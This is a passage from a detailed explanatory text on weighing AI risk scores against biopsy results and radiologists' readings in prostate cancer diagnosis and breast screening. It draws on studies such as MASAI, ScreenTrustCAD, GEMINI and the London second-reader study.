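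The choice between the two versions again depends on the threshold. In a group where 30% have significant cancer, raising the density cut-off from 0.10 to 0.15 would miss 0.6 more cancers per 100 men and avoid 12.6 more unnecessary biopsies. Men with densities between the two cut-offs would therefore have an average risk of about 5%. His own risk is probably higher, because that average includes many men with clear scans and the radiologist saw something on his. If his hospital's audit shows that about 12% of men with his grade, density and AI score have significant cancer, a biopsy is the better choice at a threshold of 10%. At a threshold of 20%, he could reasonably wait, provided that follow-up is already booked.

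## Weighing the score against a biopsy result

If the 64-year-old has the biopsy, the pathologist may find significant cancer despite a low AI risk score, or none despite a high one. Tissue normally outweighs a score because it is direct evidence, but a finding of cancer deserves more trust than a benign result. Cancer cells under the microscope are close to proof that he has cancer. A benign result means only that the needle collected no cancer that the pathologist recognised, and a dozen thin cores contain a small fraction of the gland.

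### How biopsies go wrong

A biopsy needle can miss the tumour. *Multicentre assessment of transperineal targeted prostate biopsy* compared the results of targeted cores alone with those of targeted and systematic cores combined, in men having a first biopsy.

| MRI score | Significant cancers that targeted cores missed | Significant cancer among men whose targeted cores showed none |
|---|---|---|
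| 3 | 23.0% | 34 of 395 (9%) |
| 4 | 10.2% | 94 of 398 (24%) |
| 5 | 7.5% | 70 of 201 (35%) |

Urologists miss a smaller share of cancers when the lesion is conspicuous, but a negative result is less reassuring in those men because more of them have cancer. The two columns aren't fully consistent (the counts imply a miss rate nearer 15% at score 4), but the pattern is clear. The figures are minimums, since a combined biopsy also misses some tumours.

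Many of these misses happen because the needle is aimed at the wrong spot. The urologist usually guides it by live ultrasound, so someone has to line up that image with an earlier MRI. In a study described by the American Urological Association, a radiologist traced the cores of 41 men whose high-grade cancer was found only in the systematic samples. Misalignment explained 51% of the misses. In the rest, the tumour was invisible on MRI or the radiologist had overlooked it.

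A needle can also hit the tumour and sample only its milder part. Researchers measure this by comparing the biopsy grade with the grade of the whole prostate after surgery. Pasecinic, Novacescu and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy* (2026). Across these studies, the two grades matched in 44% to about 70% of men. The grade after surgery was higher in 14% to 67% and lower in 5% to 26%. In the largest series, a British registry of 17,598 operations from 2011 to 2016, the grade stayed the same in 58.9% of cases, rose in 25.5% and fell in 15.6%.

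Upgrading was most common among men with grade group 1 on biopsy. In studies of these men specifically, 55% to 67% had a higher grade at surgery. This range probably overstates the error for grade group 1 in general, because most such men now choose monitoring and those who have surgery often have some other reason for concern.

Taking more tissue makes a biopsy less likely to understate a cancer's grade. *Spatial Distribution of Prostate Cancer Missed by MRI‐Targeted Biopsy* covers 239 men who had surgery, 33 of whom had a higher grade than their biopsy had shown. With the targeted cores alone, the number would have been 83. However, Pasecinic and colleagues report that, compared with systematic biopsy alone, combining systematic and targeted cores made upgrading less likely but roughly doubled the odds of downgrading, so more men had a biopsy that overstated their cancer's grade.

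Finally, pathologists disagree with each other. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* puts kappa for prostate grading between 0.30 and 0.70. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.4 to 0.5 for general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 for specialists. Some samples also contain a few glands that look suspicious but do not meet the criteria for cancer. Pathologists call this atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), and they agree poorly on when to use the label. An ASAP result should not reassure anyone, because in a meta-analysis cited by the American Urological Association, 12% of men with ASAP had significant cancer on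 a repeat biopsy.

### Cancer in the tissue, low score

When a pathologist finds cancer in a biopsy, the diagnosis holds whatever the AI risk score. If the focus is so small that the diagnosis is in doubt, a second pathologist or an extra stain can settle it, but an MRI-based score cannot because it contains no information about those cells.

The decision-support model of Sushentsev and colleagues missed four significant cancers. In the three men with a visible lesion, the cancer was in the area that the radiologist had reported, so the tissue result matched the scan but not the score.

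Without evidence that it predicts outcomes, a low score is no reason to choose monitoring over treatment. A low score may sometimes reflect a milder cancer, since small tumours are harder to see on MRI and all four of the missed ones were small. But developers train a detection model to separate men with cancer from men without it. To support a prognosis, they would have to follow men after diagnosis and show that, among those with the same grade, stage and PSA, the ones with lower scores did better.

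Some software does have evidence of this sort. ArteraAI sells a test, developed on tissue archives from clinical trials, that combines images of biopsy slides with clinical data. In *Prostate Cancer Diagnostics in the AI Age*, a UroToday commentary, the urologist Matthew Cooperberg accepts that the test can guide the decision whether to add hormone treatment to radiotherapy. For other decisions, he thinks it has so far only improved on an outdated risk classification. Even a prognostic score therefore needs validation for each decision it is used to guide.

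When imaging is highly suspicious, a biopsy that finds only grade group 1 cancer may have missed the cancer that caused the suspicion. Pasecinic and colleagues describe a Yale series of 110 men with grade group 1 on biopsy and a PI-RADS 5 lesion on MRI. Of the 61 whose later biopsies the researchers could assess, 43 had grade group 2 or higher. When looking for significant cancer, the urologist should handle such a result as a negative biopsy.

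### No significant cancer in the tissue, high score

A negative biopsy lowers the risk more when such biopsies find a larger share of cancers. For illustration, we can assume that this share is 85% and that pathologists never report significant cancer in a man who doesn't have it. That share is plausible for a thorough biopsy, since the American Urological Association cites a study of 300 patients in which targeted and systematic cores together found 87% of significant tumours.

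Among 100 men who each have a 60% probability of significant cancer once the urologist has combined the score with everything else, 60 have it and the biopsies find 51. Of the 49 men with a negative result, nine (18%) have cancer. If the starting probability is 10%, the biopsies miss 1.5 cancers per 100 men and 91.5 results are negative, so under 2% of men with a negative result have cancer. The table gives the probability of cancer after a negative biopsy for other starting probabilities and sensitivities.

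| Probability before biopsy | Biopsy finds 70% of cancers | Finds 85% | Finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 18% | 7% |
| 30% | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

A negative biopsy lowers the 64-year-old's risk from the audited figure of about 12% to about 2%, and he can go back to routine checks. A man who started at 60% still has a higher risk after a negative biopsy than many men accept before a first biopsy.

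The 85% is an average over all tumours and can be badly wrong for the one the software suspects. Suppose the software marks an area at the front of the prostate, the radiologist marks one at the back, and the urologist targets only the radiologist's. If the systematic cores had just a 30% chance of finding a tumour at the front, a man whose 60% risk came from that area would still have a 51% risk after a negative biopsy. *The Role of Micro-Ultrasound in Prostate Cancer Detection* notes that missed significant cancers lie disproportionately at the front of the prostate, where MRI is also least reliable. A score for the whole patient is of little help here, so the urologist needs to see which area produced it.

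Follow-up studies give a rough check on the arithmetic. Parhiala, Knaapila and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐Term Risk of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer in Biopsy‐Negative Patients*, followed 197 Finnish men whose first study biopsy had shown no cancer or only grade group 1. Over a median of 52 months, doctors diagnosed significant cancer in 18.2% of those whose original scan was PI-RADS 4 or 5 (12 men), 5.3% of those with PI-RADS 3 (3 men) and 8.1% of those with a clear scan (6 men). With so few cancers, chance could easily explain why the rate was higher after a clear scan than after a PI-RADS 3 scan. Doctors repeated the biopsy in 44% of the men with PI-RADS 4 or 5 but only 11% of those with clear scans, so some cancers in the clear-scan group may have gone undetected.

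### What to do when the results conflict

In breast units, the radiologist checks after every image-guided biopsy whether the pathology explains the image. For example, a fibroadenoma, a common benign lump, explains a smooth oval mass. If the mass is spiky and the pathology report describes only ordinary fibrous tissue, that suggests the needle missed it. Doctors call a result that doesn't explain the image discordant, and they usually take more tissue.

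Yincharoen, Sharma and Tawanwongsri (2026), in *Radiologic–Pathologic Discordance After Image-Guided Breast Biopsy*, reviewed 23 studies. In those that checked every biopsy, 1.2% to 5.3% were benign but discordant with imaging. *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy* reports a similar rate, 13 of 766 (1.7%). When doctors took more tissue from discordant lesions, typically 20% to 40% proved malignant. That range may be too high for discordant lesions as a whole, because doctors were more likely to operate on the most worrying ones.

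Prostate teams can also ask whether the biopsy result explains a high AI score. If the cores from the marked area show dense inflammation, which can look like a tumour on MRI, that probably explains the score. If they show normal gland, the score remains unexplained, and the urologist can work through four steps, starting with those that place no burden on the patient.

To check that the needle reached the target, the urologist should compare the record of where each core came from with the areas that the radiologist and the software marked. If only one core, or none, came from the software's area, a negative result is very weak evidence against the score.

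A second pathologist can check the slides for a small focus of cancer that the first one missed, and a second radiologist can reconsider whether the lesion on the scan was suspicious. *PI-RADS 2.1 is valid for detecting prostate cancer in bpMRI*, an Irish study, describes 13 men with a PI-RADS 5 scan and a benign biopsy. One had a technically poor scan, and a repeat MRI reduced his grade to PI-RADS 2. A panel reduced another man's grade to 2 after rereading his original images. Neither man needed another biopsy. Rerunning the same software on the same images can't replace this review, because it will normally produce the same score.

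**The next step is to repeat the biopsy if suspicion remains.** The other 11 Irish men had a second biopsy, and six had significant cancer. *Meeting Cancer Detection Benchmarks in MRI/Ultrasound Fusion Biopsy for Prostate Cancer* is more reassuring. Of 83 men with a PI-RADS 4 or 5 lesion and a negative biopsy, 72 showed no sign of cancer over a median of 30 months. The Irish group was tiny and included only men with the most suspicious scans, while some men in the larger group may have shown no sign of cancer only because they had no further biopsy. Parhiala and colleagues cite a study that recommends early repeat scans and biopsies when the lesion persists, whereas *Evolution of the prostate cancer diagnostic paradigm* prefers close monitoring for most men with PI-RADS 4 or 5 and a negative targeted biopsy, but favours a repeat biopsy when PSA density is 0.15 or more. That seems a sensible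 compromise, provided that the first two steps have found no fault in the original biopsy.

The American Urological Association advises against repeating a biopsy on the basis of the PSA level alone, particularly if a raised PSA prompted the first one. The urologist should use a risk calculator that accounts for the earlier negative result. The same requirement makes sense for an AI score. If the software has no input for a previous biopsy, its output is still the probability before that biopsy, and the urologist has to apply the correction described above.

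A man who has never had an MRI should have one before a repeat biopsy. Among men with a negative systematic biopsy, later MRI scans showed a suspicious area in 36% to 90%, and biopsies targeting that area found significant cancer in 21% to 60% of those men. The ranges are wide because the studies defined "suspicious" differently.

A second biopsy should also differ from the first. If the two were independent, another negative result would lower the man's risk from 18% to about 3%. But if the first biopsy missed a tumour because of its position, repeating the same plan may well miss it again. If the repeat had only a 30% chance of finding the tumour, a second negative would leave his risk at about 14%. Inserting the needle through the skin in front of the rectum can make the front of the gland easier to reach. Doing the biopsy inside the MRI scanner avoids the alignment problem, though few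 hospitals offer it and it does not allow systematic cores.

A man who does not have an immediate repeat biopsy still needs follow-up. The American Urological Association says that a negative biopsy alone is no reason to stop screening, since 5% to 25% of men who have another biopsy soon afterwards have significant cancer. The normal screening interval is two to four years, or less if the risk is higher. A new MRI can show whether the suspicious area is changing. *Evaluating the biopsy-negative prostate lesions* covers 104 men who had repeat scans and biopsies. None of the 19 whose lesion had shrunk or faded had significant cancer, compared with 22 of the 42 whose lesion had progressed. A high AI risk score is therefore a weak reason for another biopsy if the lesion is shrinking.

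### Why agreement with biopsy does not prove a score right

Developers usually train and test these scores on biopsy results, so biopsy errors become part of the model. This problem is separate from the lack of results for men who never had a biopsy, and it would remain even if every man had one.

If 300 of 1,000 men have significant cancer and biopsies find 255 of the cancers, a study that relies on those biopsies will record the other 45 men as cancer-free. A perfect score would flag all 300, but the study would count 45 of them as false alarms. A worse score that flagged only the 255 would appear to have 100% sensitivity and specificity. If the 45 missed tumours tend to lie in the same place, such as the front of the gland, training a model on the biopsy results would push it towards the worse score. The model and the biopsy would then both wrongly indicate, for the same reason, that these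 men were healthy.

The error also affects what the score's percentage means. If developers calibrated the score against biopsies, 60% is the probability that a biopsy will find significant cancer. The probability of having it is higher, because biopsies miss some cancers. If biopsies detect 85% of them, about 71 of every 100 men with that score have cancer. Sixty test positive, and nearly 11 of the 40 who test negative have a cancer that the needle missed. The risk after a negative biopsy is therefore about 26%, compared with the 18% worked out earlier. The urologist should check which of the two probabilities the score represents before calculating this risk.

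There are better reference standards than biopsy, but each has a drawback. Surgical specimens show the whole gland, but they are available only from men whose cancer seemed serious enough to remove. Long follow-up reveals many missed cancers, but it also picks up new ones, and the software will have changed by then.

### Software that reads the biopsy slides

Software that analyses the digitised slides is likely to help most with grading, because pathologists disagree most about it. In PANDA, a public competition based on more than 10,000 scanned biopsies, the best programs reached a kappa of 0.87 with expert pathologists. According to UroToday, this is higher than the experts' agreement with each other. Such programs learn from pathologists' grades, so a high kappa means that they grade like the experts. This is useful for consistency but does not show that the grades are correct.

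AI programs that read biopsy slides are good at spotting cancer. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a program identified all 109 malignant slides in an outside test set, while the consensus of 11 pathologists missed two. The program correctly classified 38 of the 41 benign slides, and the pathologists correctly classified 39. Results like these don't always carry over to other laboratories. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* describes limited generalisability as a recurring finding in validation studies.

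The best evidence from routine care is Articulate Pro, a study by Browning and colleagues. Three NHS hospitals introduced a program called Paige Prostate and used it on 1,049 cases. The study team included staff from Paige, which makes the program. In one phase, pathologists at two of the hospitals completed each report without AI, locked it, and only then opened the software's output. Certain disagreements went to a second pathologist.

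The process changed 21 of 386 reports (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes were to the grade. The other two changed benign reports, one to grade group 1 cancer and one to atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP). Local panels judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's care. In one case, a reduction from grade group 3 to 2 made monitoring an option, although the man chose treatment.

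In the published list of changes, the final grade matched the software's proposal in only nine of the 19 grade changes. In two cases the software suggested raising a grade of 3 to 4, and the pathologists lowered it to 2. Much of the benefit seems to have come from prompting a second human look. The process required 142 second opinions, and since there was no comparison group, some of the 21 reports might have changed if a colleague had reviewed the same slides without AI.

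Once pathologists could consult the software at any point, they ordered fewer extra stains. The share of cases needing them fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. Average reporting time fell by 30 hours at one hospital but did not clearly change at the other two. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

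The software also had false negatives. In the locked-report phase, it cleared 11 cases that the pathologists finally reported as suspicious or malignant, including two definite cancers. Its true error rate may be higher, because the reference standard was the pathologist's diagnosis after seeing the AI's output. If both missed a focus of cancer, the study would have counted the case as correctly benign.

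Slide-reading software can remove only part of the 18% risk of cancer that remains after the man's negative biopsy. Suppose the needle missed the tumour in eight of the nine men with undetected cancer, and the pathologist overlooked it on the slide in the ninth. A perfect program would find the ninth man's cancer but clear the other eight, because their slides contain no tumour. The risk among the 48 men whose slides it cleared would still be 17%. A benign result from both the pathologist and the program therefore confirms the reading of the sample but adds almost no information about the rest of the gland.

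There may be an exception, because tumours can alter the tissue around them. Chelebian, Avenel and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of tumour indicating morphological changes in benign prostate biopsies through AI*, trained a model on benign biopsies from one Swedish hospital to predict which men would be diagnosed with significant cancer within 30 months. In 43 test patients it had an AUC of 0.82. It flagged 11 of the 12 men who were later diagnosed with significant cancer and 10 of the other 31, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If that held up, a positive result would raise the 18% to about 39%. But 12 cancers are very few, and the biopsies were taken between 1997 and 2016 without MRI targeting. The model may also flag inflammation as a sign of cancer. For now, a positive result might justify a closer look at where the needle went, but it is too uncertain to justify another biopsy by itself.

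## Resolving disagreement between the score and the image reader

Some disagreements arise before a biopsy, when the radiologist sees nothing worrying on a scan that the software scores as high risk, or reports a suspicious area on one that it scores as low. The best evidence on how to settle them comes from breast screening. In most European programmes, two people read every mammogram, and the clinic recalls the woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. When the two readers differ, a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall her. The NHS calls this arbitration, and Swedish and German programmes call it a consensus discussion or conference. Researchers have added AI to this system in several ways, and each leads to a different kind of disagreement.

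### Reading workflows and who decides

In the first workflow, the software acts as an independent reader. It either replaces one of the two human readers or joins them as a third, and the humans record their opinions before they can see its output. Any disagreement is therefore visible, and a panel that can see the AI's marks settles it. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), the panel consisted of the two original readers and a programme director. Some NHS centres arbitrate only when readers disagree, and others arbitrate every proposed recall. Of the five screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, three followed the first rule and two the second. Under the first rule, if the software and the only human reader both recommend recall, the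 woman is recalled without further discussion.

In the second workflow, the software supports the radiologist during the reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a "safety net" used at 12 German sites. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the region and prompted the radiologist to look again. The same radiologist was therefore the first to settle the disagreement. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times. They rejected it 1,156 times and accepted it 1,077 times, and the accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. A second radiologist also read each mammogram, so some of those cancers might have been found anyway.

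The same software tagged 59% of the mammograms as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to the consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. Radiologists who suspected cancer on a mammogram tagged as normal were usually wrong, but a programme that followed the tag instead would have missed those 20 cancers.

In the third workflow, triage, the score determines how many radiologists read the scan. If the score is low, one radiologist reads it instead of two. This prevents some disagreements, because a second radiologist who might have objected never sees the images. The single reader may still disagree with the score, and can settle the conflict alone or refer it to a meeting. The Swedish MASAI trial, described below, used this workflow.

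The number of disagreements also depends on the cut-off. The German safety net produced about 11 alerts for each cancer found after a reader accepted an alert. In GEMINI, a Scottish study with a much lower cut-off, senior readers reviewed about 122 mammograms for each extra cancer they found.

### When only the software is suspicious

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI program read each mammogram independently. Any mammogram that at least one of them flagged went to a panel for consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reported what the panels did with each combination of flags.

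| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, yet cancer was more than six times as common among the women recalled after an AI-only flag. The panels may have distrusted the software and dismissed too many of its flags, but the higher cancer rate does not prove this, because it covers only the 86 women they recalled and leaves out the 1,800 they did not.

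A panel could produce the same pattern while applying one standard to every case. Suppose it recalls any woman whose probability of cancer seems to be at least 2%. Most cases flagged only by the AI show almost nothing visible, since two radiologists have already passed them, but a few show a clear lesion that both overlooked. The panel recalls those few women, and many of them have cancer. A radiologist's flag more often points to something visible but ambiguous, with a risk of perhaps 3%. The panel therefore recalls a far larger share of these women and finds cancer in a smaller share of those it recalls.

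The cancer rate among the 1,800 women not recalled would decide the matter. If 36 or more of them had a cancer that further tests could have found, their average risk would have been at least 2%, and the panels' standard would look too strict. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers planned to check this after allowing time for missed cancers to appear. They also accepted that the recall rate might be low because the signs on the images were less obvious, rather than because of mistrust.

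The table is better evidence about the women whom the panels recalled. When two radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, 351 of the 360 recalls were false alarms and nine found cancer. A panel that took the missing AI flag into account might have avoided some of the false alarms, but it might also have missed some of the cancers.

Two other studies give a rough idea of whether recalling more AI-only cases would help. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Two or three senior readers reviewed each case that the AI had flagged but routine reading had cleared. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI was a third reader for 15,356 women.

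| Study | Flagged only by AI | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |

The German panels recalled about four times as large a share of the AI-only cases as the stricter panels did, but found only slightly more cancers per 100 cases flagged. This suggests that the stricter panels were not dismissing many cancers that a recall would have revealed. The evidence is weak because the three studies used different cut-offs and populations, and the comparison is based on 40 cancers in total.

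GEMINI also shows that a second discussion can be worthwhile. Four of its 11 extra cancers had already been through arbitration during routine reading, where the arbitrator decided against recall without access to the AI's output.

### Cancers that arbitration overruled

Researchers need old mammograms and long follow-up to find out what happens to women after a panel dismisses an AI flag. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres, most of them screened in 2016, and counted cancers diagnosed within 39 months. They compared the original two readers with a pair made up of the original first reader and a Google program. Some Google staff were on the study team. The program could not process about 9% of the women's mammograms. For the rest, 22 readers working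 in pairs arbitrated the 8,732 cases that the centres' rules sent to them.

The next table gives the share of cancers flagged by at least one member of each pair and the share the panel recalled. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, usually because of symptoms.

| | Two people: before / after arbitration | One person and AI: before / after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 92.3% |
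| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% / 5.9% | 32.4% / 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% / 5.5% | 34.0% / 8.1% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 91.3% / 96.5% | 88.2% / 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the human-AI pair flagged more than twice as many of the cancers found later as the two human readers did. Arbitration removed most of that advantage, leaving sensitivity at 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures look low because they include cancers that nobody found until up to three years later.

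The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round. The 13 are the clearest mistakes, since the original readers had seen enough to act on. But panels dismissed a similar share of such cancers when both readers were human, so these errors also happen without AI.

Researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked the right place in 44 of them, although in 20 of those it had also marked places without cancer. In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another. In the other 36, its marks were in the wrong place. Some of those 36 flags may have been coincidence, because the AI also marked something in 7% of women without cancer. Recalling these 36 women might not have helped, because the clinic would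 have first investigated the wrong part of the breast.

Against these 93 cases, the panels correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Of the roughly 2,400 women whose AI recalls they dismissed, 3.9% had cancer within 39 months. Recalling all of these women would have raised the recall rate from about 4% to 9%, with about 25 false alarms for every cancer. The AI's marks would have been right for only about half of the cancers. The panels were therefore right to be selective, but they lacked a good way to pick out the few dozen women in that group whose cancer was already visible and correctly marked.

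Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mistakes. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI arrangement. Readers may have dismissed a mark because the area had not changed since the earlier mammogram, knowing that the program does not use earlier images. The 93 cases also averaged 1.27 wrong marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, and a few wrong marks could easily make readers distrust a correct one. The program also displayed its marks without their scores, so the panel could not tell a borderline mark from one far above the cut-off.

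The extra flags also led to more arbitration. With AI replacing the second reader, the share of women needing it rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the one that arbitrated every recall. If one arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. A centre planning this change needs to free up time for its arbitrators as well as count the readings it saves.

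The readers' decisions did not affect any woman's care, and experts who knew the diagnosis marked the cancers' locations. Nobody knows how many of the 44 correctly marked cancers the clinic would have confirmed in 2016 if it had recalled the women.

### What the MASAI trial tested

MASAI is the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Researchers in southern Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

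| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Ruling out that increase is still valuable because the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

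Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of 420 and 355. Two random groups of equal size should have had about the same number of cancers to find, so the extra 65 were due to chance, to finding cancers years before they would have caused symptoms, or to finding some that would never have caused symptoms. Any of these raises the measured sensitivity, but only earlier detection of dangerous cancers helps women. Encouragingly, most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not rise.

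The trial compared two complete ways of working. The AI group differed from the other in the number of readers, the visible scores, the marks on the images and an instruction to recall the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The results show that these changes worked together, but they don't separate the effect of each one, so they don't show how much weight a radiologist should give a score of 10 on a mammogram that looks normal.

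Radiologists in the trial also often disagreed with the software. Despite the instruction, they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 490 were in this category. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Comparing the two trial groups as a whole cannot show whether the radiologists were right not to recall the other 301. To measure that, researchers would have to take women with the same score and similarly normal-looking mammograms and recall a random half of them.

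The software did not analyse the control group's mammograms during the trial, so nobody could compare how radiologists read similar cases with and without a score. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie that her team is now scoring those mammograms, which would allow this comparison (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*).

Women who score 10 can have very different risks. Among those first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in 28% of the top 1% but in 3% of the others who scored 10. The meaning of a score can also change with the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that a newer version of the MASAI software gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, while an older version did so for 87.1%.

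For similar reasons, averaging the results of different workflows makes little sense. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, combined MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, and calculated that AI increased cancer detection by 13%. The reviewers advised against using the figure because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

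### A procedure for disagreement before biopsy

Evidence from breast screening supports a procedure in which the reader commits to an opinion, examines what the software marked, explains the difference and then chooses the next test. Nobody has tested the whole sequence in a trial, but the same steps make sense for a prostate MRI. For example, the 64-year-old's radiologist might report one PI-RADS 3 area at the back of the gland, while the software gives a high score because of an area at the front.

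The radiologist should record her first reading, including the grade and the location of anything suspicious, before opening the AI's output. Once she has seen the score, she can't be sure what she would have concluded without it, and the hospital can't later count how often she and the AI were each right. In MASAI, the AI's marks on the images stayed hidden until the end of the reading, but radiologists could see the score from the start, so their first opinions were not fully independent of it.

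Next, she should look at every region the software marked, on every view or sequence that shows it. She should judge each mark separately, because one wrong mark doesn't make the others wrong. If the product can display a score for each region, the hospital should turn that on. She should also recheck the rest of the scan, since in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers in London the tumour was somewhere the software had not marked.

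If she still disagrees, she should name the information that explains the difference. The senior readers in GEMINI did this for the 1,290 AI flags that they dismissed:

- no notable change since the previous mammogram (53.6%)
- benign features in the marked area (30.2%)
- calcium in a blood vessel (7.0%)
- a scar or other change from earlier surgery (2.6%)
- no lesion visible (2.4%)
- an earlier investigation of the same area that found no cancer (1.6%)

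Most of these explain the disagreement, because they point to information the software lacked or misread. "No lesion visible" only restates the disagreement, so it is a reason to ask a colleague. A lack of change also deserves some caution, since slow-growing cancers can look much the same for years, and this may have misled the London panels. For the 64-year-old, a good explanation would be that the software marked the band of normal muscle and fibrous tissue at the front of the prostate, which also looks dark on MRI.

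The same step applies when the reader is suspicious and the score is low. A low score should not cancel a specific finding that the radiologist can point to. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, about a quarter of the recalls at scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump, which the software could not take into account. Lehnen and colleagues describe 13 cancers that scored below the AI's cut-off. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and one of those had a score of 2 out of 10.

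The final step is to decide what to do next. If the marked area looks suspicious and has no harmless explanation, the clinic should recall the woman. A recall usually begins with more imaging, and in the German programme only about a quarter of recalled women went on to a biopsy. The threshold for recall can therefore be lower than the threshold for biopsy, as it is for ordering a prostate MRI. If the finding is ambiguous or the image is poor, a magnified view or ultrasound of the breast, or a repeat of a blurred MRI sequence, may resolve the disagreement.

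Early follow-up suits a woman with a high score and nothing definite to investigate. Warren and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. In their study, the panels dismissed AI recalls for about 2,400 women, 80 of whom had a cancer that appeared later, so an extra mammogram after a year would find at most one cancer per 30 women. The real yield would be lower, because some cancers would surface within the year and others would still be invisible on the mammogram. Even a third of that maximum would be slightly better than ordinary screening in the same study, which found about one cancer per 130 women.

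The decision is easier if the 64-year-old is having a biopsy anyway. Unless the radiologist can explain the area at the front, the urologist can take two extra cores from it, which adds little to the burden of the procedure. If he has no biopsy planned, the urologist can calculate the probability twice, as described earlier, once counting the score fully and once ignoring it. If the two results fall on opposite sides of his threshold, a second radiologist should read the scan before anyone decides.

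Who is allowed to dismiss a high score also matters. In the German safety-net study, a radiologist could reject an alert without consulting anyone. Sending all 1,156 rejected alerts to the consensus conference would have added at most 3.6% to the 32,341 conferences held in that group. When software raises so few alerts, a second opinion on every rejection seems worth the time. A hospital whose software flags 12% of women, as in GEMINI, would probably have to reserve second opinions for the highest scores and for rejections without a clear explanation.

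## How clinicians misjudge the weight of a score

The procedures described so far depend on clinicians giving the right number the right weight, but in experiments many don't. Some give an automated output too little weight (automation neglect), while others give it too much, sometimes following it when it is wrong (automation bias). The same radiologist can make both errors on different scans, so a hospital can't assume that its staff are simply too sceptical or too trusting.

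### A chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

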